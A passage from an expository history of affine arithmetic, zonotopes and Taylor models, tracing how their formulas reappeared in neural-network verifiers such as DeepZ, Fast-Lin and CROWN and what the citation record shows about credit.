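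Verifiers for such networks often split on neurons instead, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In the small network, if z₁ ≤ 0, then y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2. If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, but splitting on z₂ as well gives either y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂, both at most 2. Five bounds thus prove y ≤ 2. With affine bounds, no number of cuts parallel to the axes can prove this. The number of cases can still double with every unstable neuron, regardless of the number of inputs.

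### Affine arithmetic on networks that represent shapes

Networks that describe solid objects have only three inputs, the coordinates of a point in space. The output is negative inside the object, positive outside, and 0 on the surface. Finding that surface is Comba and Stolfi's curve problem with a network in place of the formula. Nicholas Sharp and Alec Jacobson's *Spelunking the Deep* addresses this problem using affine arithmetic, under its original name. Computer graphics researchers had already been applying affine arithmetic to ordinary formulas. For example, *Interval methods for ray casting implicit surfaces with affine arithmetic* (de Cusatis Junior, de Figueiredo and Gattass, 1999) studied it as a replacement for intervals when finding where a line of sight meets a surface.

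Affine forms suit this task because the region does not have to be parallel to the axes. A piece of a ray with midpoint c and half-length vector v is c + vε₁, where all three coordinates share one noise symbol. Interval arithmetic would have to use the whole box around the segment, as Comba and Stolfi pointed out in 1993. Sharp and Jacobson's program moves along the ray in steps. If the bound over the next step excludes 0, the program takes the step and makes the following one 1.5 times as long. Otherwise, it halves the step and tries again.

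To answer questions about whole regions, the program builds a tree of boxes, splitting each box across its longest side. It stops splitting a box that is entirely inside or outside the object, or so small that it lies within 0.001 of the surface. The program can therefore miss details smaller than 0.001.

Sharp and Jacobson compared several kinds of bounds on networks with seven hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on ten shapes. They measured how large a box can be if the bound is to exclude 0 for at least half of all randomly placed boxes of that size:

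| Bound | Time per box, relative to one network evaluation | Box volume (× 10⁻³) | Relative time to cast rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.3 | Below 0.001 | 34.3 |
| Intervals with slopes | 8.6 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| Affine, input symbols only | 6.7 | 0.267 | 1 |
| Affine, largest terms kept | 69 | 0.906 | 9.7 |
| Affine, all symbols | 96.4 | 3.499 | 8.4 |

The fastest method for rays, which keeps only the input symbols, is the same as Messine's AF1. Keeping all symbols takes 14 times as long per box but allows boxes with 13 times the volume, so the two methods cover nearly the same volume per unit of time. Sharp and Jacobson found that keeping all symbols was better for most questions about regions, although AF1 was about three times faster at finding the closest point on a surface.

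The second row is relevant to Neumaier's question of how affine arithmetic compares with slopes. The short affine form takes less time per box than a slope-based method and can handle boxes with six times the volume. This comparison covers only one kind of small network, but it tests both methods on a long computation.

With affine bounds, the program built the tree for one shape in 0.61 seconds on a graphics processor. Sampling the network on a grid fine enough for the same accuracy would have taken 5.3 billion evaluations and 193 seconds. Testing whether two objects intersect took 0.08 seconds, compared with several minutes for a grid.

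The method is less attractive for larger networks because the full forms become too long. Above roughly 1,000 neurons, Sharp and Jacobson suggest keeping only the largest terms. They leave out rounding errors, so the computed bounds are not strictly sound. In a million randomly chosen regions, they found no value that fell outside the bounds by more than rounding could explain.

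## What the citation record shows

Many formulas from affine arithmetic reappear in network verifiers, but this does not prove that anyone copied them. For example, several arguments lead to the band for an unstable ReLU, so separate groups could easily have found it independently. To learn which groups knew of each other's work, we have to look at what their papers cite.

A reasonable test is to call a device *inherited* if the later work credits the older one for it or runs the older work's code, and *derived again* if the later work has the same formula, gives its own derivation and credits no older source. The credit must concern the device itself. For example, the DeepZ paper cites Fast-Lin as a rival verifier, not as the source of DeepZ's band.

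A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. They may have learned an idea from a lecture, or cited a more convenient source than the original. For example, Neumaier, an expert on the interval literature, credited affine arithmetic to de Figueiredo and Stolfi, although Comba and Stolfi had published it first.

### From computer graphics to program analysis

Affine arithmetic reached network verification through program analysis. Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot, at the French research agency CEA, worked on *abstract interpretation*, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for computing sound bounds on everything a program can do. Such an analysis needs an *abstract domain*, a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, with a sound rule for each kind of program statement.

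The domain in Goubault and Putot's *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (2009) clearly derives from affine arithmetic. The paper describes the domain as "based on affine arithmetic" and cites Comba and Stolfi for the method. FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser, was already using a preliminary version of the domain by then.

Goubault and Putot had to add a way to handle branches, because the formulas used in computer graphics had none. In one of their examples, a function returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, and the program then subtracts x from the result. With x = ε₁, they represent the function's result on both branches as y = ε₁ + η₁, where η₁ is a new symbol between −1 and 1. Subtracting x leaves η₁, so the difference lies in [−1, 1], the tightest possible interval.

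Another zonotope encloses the same pairs (x, y) in half the area, but its forms contain two new symbols in place of ε₁. Subtracting the input ε₁ from y then gives [−3, 3], a worse bound than the larger zonotope gives, because its forms no longer show how the result depends on the input. Goubault and Putot therefore compare sets while keeping the meaning of the input symbols fixed.

*The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2009) presents a version of the domain for APRON, a public library of abstract domains. It cites Comba and Stolfi for affine forms, and Kühn and Girard for ways to limit the number of noise symbols. It does not cite Berz and Makino. The "Taylor" in the name probably refers to the first-order Taylor expansions that the program uses for functions such as square roots.

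One of their tests suggests why affine forms appealed to program analysts. It comes from an industrial program that approximates √A by repeating an update step. For A in [16, 20], the true range of √A is about [4, 4.47]. After five steps, the domains gave these bounds:

| Domain | Bound on √A | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.51, 8.44] | 0.0001 |
| Octagons (limits on sums and differences of two variables) | [0.51, 7.91] | 0.01 |
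| Polyhedra (any linear inequalities) | [2.22, 6.56] | 310 |
| Taylor1+ | [3.97, 4.51] | 0.001 |

Taylor1+ did less well on an industrial filter whose loop can run forever. It computed the bound [−3.81, 4.81] in half a second, about six times as wide as the true range of [−0.20, 1.20]. But intervals and octagons gave no finite bound, and the polyhedra computation was still running after 24 hours.

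Program analysts kept reading the older literature. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) credits Comba and Stolfi and draws on later work in applied mathematics that extended affine forms with products of two noise symbols.

### What reached DeepZ

AI2 brought zonotopes from program analysis to neural networks, and DeepZ, by Singh and colleagues, builds on AI2. They cite Taylor1+ for the zonotope domain, which they say builds on affine arithmetic. They call affine arithmetic "fast and exact for affine transformations", which makes it attractive for networks, but they do not cite Comba and Stolfi for it.

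The phrase "affine arithmetic" alone would be weaker evidence, because elsewhere in the same paper it refers to the weighted sums that the network computes, as opposed to its activation functions.

DeepZ's definition of a zonotope allows each noise symbol a range narrower than [−1, 1], a detail that may come from another paper by the same French group. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010), by Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, also cites Comba and Stolfi. It combines zonotopes with other domains so that an analysis can cut a zonotope at a branch condition. For example, if x = ε₁ and the program takes the branch x ≥ 0, the analysis can restrict ε₁ to [0, 1]. AI2, which cuts a zonotope at every unstable ReLU, cites this paper. DeepZ allows the narrower ranges even though it never cuts a zonotope.

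DeepZ inherited affine forms and shared noise symbols. It also inherited its protection against rounding errors, which Singh and colleagues credit to Miné's 2004 work on program analysis. The lines it uses for activation functions have a different origin.

Taylor1+ approximates a function of one variable by its first-order Taylor expansion rather than the Chebyshev line. For √x on [0.25, 1.75], the error is at least a third larger than with the Chebyshev line. For a ReLU, this method would give a slope of 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the midpoint. It fails on the small network from the earlier sections because both midpoints are 0, where ReLU has no derivative.

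Taylor1+ could instead treat the ReLU as a program with two branches and join the results. Ghorbal and colleagues set each coefficient of the joined form to the number closest to 0 that lies between the two branches' coefficients. For example, joining 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂ and 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ gives 2 + ε₂ + 3ε_U, where ε_U is a separate unknown in each quantity. One branch of a ReLU is the constant 0, so the coefficients of all old symbols become 0. For an input in [−2, 2], the output is 1 + ε_U, and the bound for the small network is [0, 4], the same as with intervals, while DeepZ's rule gives [−1, 3].

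So Singh and colleagues could not have taken their ReLU band from the Taylor1+ paper. They present it as their own contribution, although Stolfi and de Figueiredo's 2003 introduction already contains the same minimum-area argument. The DeepZ paper is only three citations away from that introduction. It cites the Taylor1+ paper, which cites Goubault and Putot's 2008 paper, which cites the introduction. Someone in the DeepZ group may have read the introduction, but nothing in their paper shows it. By the test above, the Chebyshev line for ReLU and the min-range line for sigmoid and tanh both count as derived again.

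Stolfi's bibliography of affine arithmetic lists the DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues and quotes the sentence about affine transformations. The entry's author list stops after three names, the journal's name is shortened with dots, and the comment field is empty. The entry looks like the output of an automatic literature search, so it is weak evidence that Stolfi read the paper. His entry for Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot's 2010 paper includes a comment describing it as important.

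### Verifiers with other starting points

Wong and Kolter came from optimisation and derived their bound from the dual of a linear program. They place their work in *robust optimisation*, which seeks solutions that remain good when some of the data can vary within a bounded set. Interval arithmetic addresses a similar problem, but their references include nothing on affine arithmetic, Taylor models, McCormick's relaxations or other interval methods.

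Wong and Kolter credit the triangle that encloses each unstable ReLU to Rüdiger Ehlers, who used it in 2017 as one step of an exact search in a verifier called Planet. They use the triangle on its own and compute the neurons' input ranges differently. The top edge of the triangle is the chord that McCormick's rules would also give, but they credit only Ehlers.

Weng and colleagues derived Fast-Lin's bounds without a linear program. None of their roughly fifty references concerns affine arithmetic, Taylor models, McCormick or interval methods. Most are about attacks on networks, defences against them, exact solvers, and complexity theory, which they use to prove that even approximate verification is hard.

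Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method are the clearest case of two groups deriving the same band separately. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the match and refer readers to the appendix of Wong and Kolter's paper for a different justification of the same choice. Researchers can thus derive a formula again even when they cite the earlier work, as long as they say how the two results are related.

CROWN was developed directly from Fast-Lin, and four of its five authors had also worked on Fast-Lin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the CROWN paper, describes its main step as unwrapping the activation functions one layer at a time, and uses the word "back-propagate", in quotation marks, for working back to the inputs. Its background section covers only research on neural networks, including a verifier based on zonotopes, and does not mention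 Schichl and Neumaier's recursive backward underestimation from 2005.

The other verifiers start from symbolic equations (ReluVal and Neurify), abstract interpretation (DeepPoly) or CROWN itself (auto_LiRPA). It remains open whether these four inherited their methods from the older field. ReluVal took at least one technique from that field, the smear function used in interval optimisation. Singh and Gehr worked on both DeepZ and DeepPoly, so they knew of affine arithmetic when they wrote the DeepPoly paper. This does not show that DeepPoly's backward substitution came from affine arithmetic, which has no such step.

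### What the reviewers of DeepZ noticed

The public reviews of the 2018 DeepZ paper by Singh and colleagues show how far back experts looked when judging its novelty. The second reviewer thought that, for ReLU networks, the method seemed equivalent or very close to one in another paper from the same year, which had already been shown to be equivalent to Wong and Kolter's method. The reviewer wrote that, without a clear comparison, the similarity "casts a shadow" on the novelty of using zonotopes for networks, but did see something new in the support for other activation functions and the treatment of rounding.

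The second reviewer also asked why the enclosure had to be a parallelogram when Planet's triangle was tighter. A zonotope needs a centre of symmetry, which a triangle lacks.

The first reviewer called DeepZ rather straightforward and mentioned the classical work on zonotopes. The second suggested dropping the word "zonotopes" because people in machine learning rarely used it, which would have removed one of the few terms that point readers to the older literature. The third compared DeepZ mainly with AI2. None of the three named affine arithmetic or asked how its users had approximated nonlinear functions.

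In the published paper, Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ is as precise as Fast-Lin but do not explain that the two verifiers use the same band.

Later papers state the link to affine arithmetic more openly. *Spelunking the Deep* keeps the name "affine arithmetic", and Xie and Alanwar call the Chebyshev mode a precedent for their polynomials. But the first paper comes from computer graphics and the second from control, fields where researchers were already using affine arithmetic or zonotopes.

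### Device by device

The last column shows whether the later researchers credit an older source for the device:

| Device | Older form | Later form | Credited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine forms with shared noise symbols | Comba and Stolfi | DeepZ | Yes, through Taylor1+ |
| Private error term for each quantity | Messine; Goubault and Putot | Hybrid zonotope of Mirman and colleagues | Yes, to Goubault and Putot |
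| Margin for rounding errors | Miné | DeepZ | Yes |
| Chebyshev line | Stolfi and de Figueiredo | ReLU band in Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin and DeepZ | No |
| Min-range line | Affine arithmetic | Sigmoid and tanh in DeepZ | No |
| Chord above a convex function | McCormick | Triangle in Wong and Kolter's method | Only to Planet |
| Linear bounds passed backward | Schichl and Neumaier | Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin | No |
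| The same, with separate slopes | Schichl and Neumaier | CROWN, DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA | Open |
| Two linear bounds passed forward | Mitsos and colleagues | ReluVal, Neurify | Open |
| Polynomial with a remainder interval | Berz and Makino | POLAR, Verisig 2.0 | Yes, under the name Taylor model |

The credited techniques are mostly ways to represent a set or a function. They had names and often came with software, so people who adopted them had something specific to cite. A rule for choosing a line takes so little algebra that anyone who needs one can derive it in an afternoon. A missing citation is therefore less surprising for the Chebyshev line than it would be for a system such as affine arithmetic.

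### Who invented Taylor models?

The interval community had already argued over a similar question. In 2002, Neumaier traced Taylor models, which he called Taylor forms, to Lanford, who used Taylor series with error bounds around 1980 in the first proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture. The conjecture concerns how simple systems become chaotic as their cycles repeatedly double in length. Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer published a detailed account of the method in 1984, with Fortran code and rules for rounding, arithmetic, composition and functions defined by equations. Neumaier described Berz and Makino's work as independent and credited them with popularizing the method.

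Makino and Berz reply that the earlier methods were not Taylor methods and lacked high-order enclosures, whose error shrinks with a high power of the domain's width.

The first part of this reply fits some of the ultra-arithmetic that Kaucher, Miranker and others developed around 1980. Neumaier found its philosophy very close to that of Berz, but expanding in Chebyshev polynomials is a different method from using a Taylor series. If Neumaier describes them correctly, the objection does not fit Lanford or Eckmann and colleagues, who computed with the coefficients of Taylor series and a bound on the remainder.

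The second part depends on how someone uses that bound. According to Neumaier, the 1984 version and the one in COSY, Berz and Makino's software, differ as follows:

| | Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer | Berz and Makino |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Narrow intervals | Floating-point numbers |
| Remainder | A norm bound (a single number that limits its size) | An interval |
| Number of variables | Two complex variables | Any number |
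| Software in 2002 | Not available | Free for academic research |

A norm bound can also be of high order. For the third-order Taylor polynomial of eˣ on [−r, r], bounding the remainder by the sum of the absolute values of all omitted terms gives 0.052 for r = 1, 0.0029 for r = 0.5 and 0.00017 for r = 0.25. Each halving of r divides the bound by 17 or 18, close to the factor of 16 expected from a fourth-order error. For r = 1, the resulting remainder interval has width 0.103, slightly narrower than the 0.113 of the Taylor model in the earlier section.

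The objection would hold for a program that computed the bound once for r = 1 and reused it for smaller domains. At r = 0.25, the bound would be about 300 times too large. But that would be a fault in how the program used the bound, and recomputing it for each domain restores the high order.

In 1962, Moore used Taylor expansions with error intervals, but he computed the error in a separate step. This often gave much wider bounds than computing the error together with the polynomial, as Eckmann and colleagues did, and later Berz and Makino. Neumaier estimates that on narrow intervals, the joint computation makes the error bound smaller by a factor of about d + 1 for a method of order d.

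Eckmann and colleagues restricted their work to two complex variables and left the extension to more variables to the reader, which is a better argument for Berz and Makino. But Neumaier also cites Kaucher's 1987 program, which computed with Taylor forms in any number of real variables and used them to solve partial differential equations. Berz and Makino's library followed in 1996 and was more efficient.

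Neumaier was not a neutral judge. He pointed out that he had used first-order Taylor models in a paper of his own, and by calling the method "Taylor forms" he presented it as an extension of centred forms, which he had written about extensively. Still, he saw no real competitor to Berz and Makino's method for computing sound bounds on integrals over many variables.

He also complained about their citations. Their paper on such integrals cited Kaucher and Miranker's book, which treats only one variable, and three other books unrelated to integrating functions. It omitted earlier work on sound integration in up to three dimensions. The citation of Kaucher and Miranker does show that they knew of at least part of the work from around 1980 when they wrote the paper.

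Credit for first combining Taylor polynomials with error bounds in a full arithmetic therefore belongs to Lanford and to Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer. Berz and Makino still deserve credit for the methods they built on this arithmetic, such as the linear dominated bounder and preconditioning. Neumaier's view that they found the arithmetic independently is plausible. They chose different kinds of coefficients and remainders, and they were writing software for particle beams, while Lanford and Eckmann's group wanted to prove theorems.
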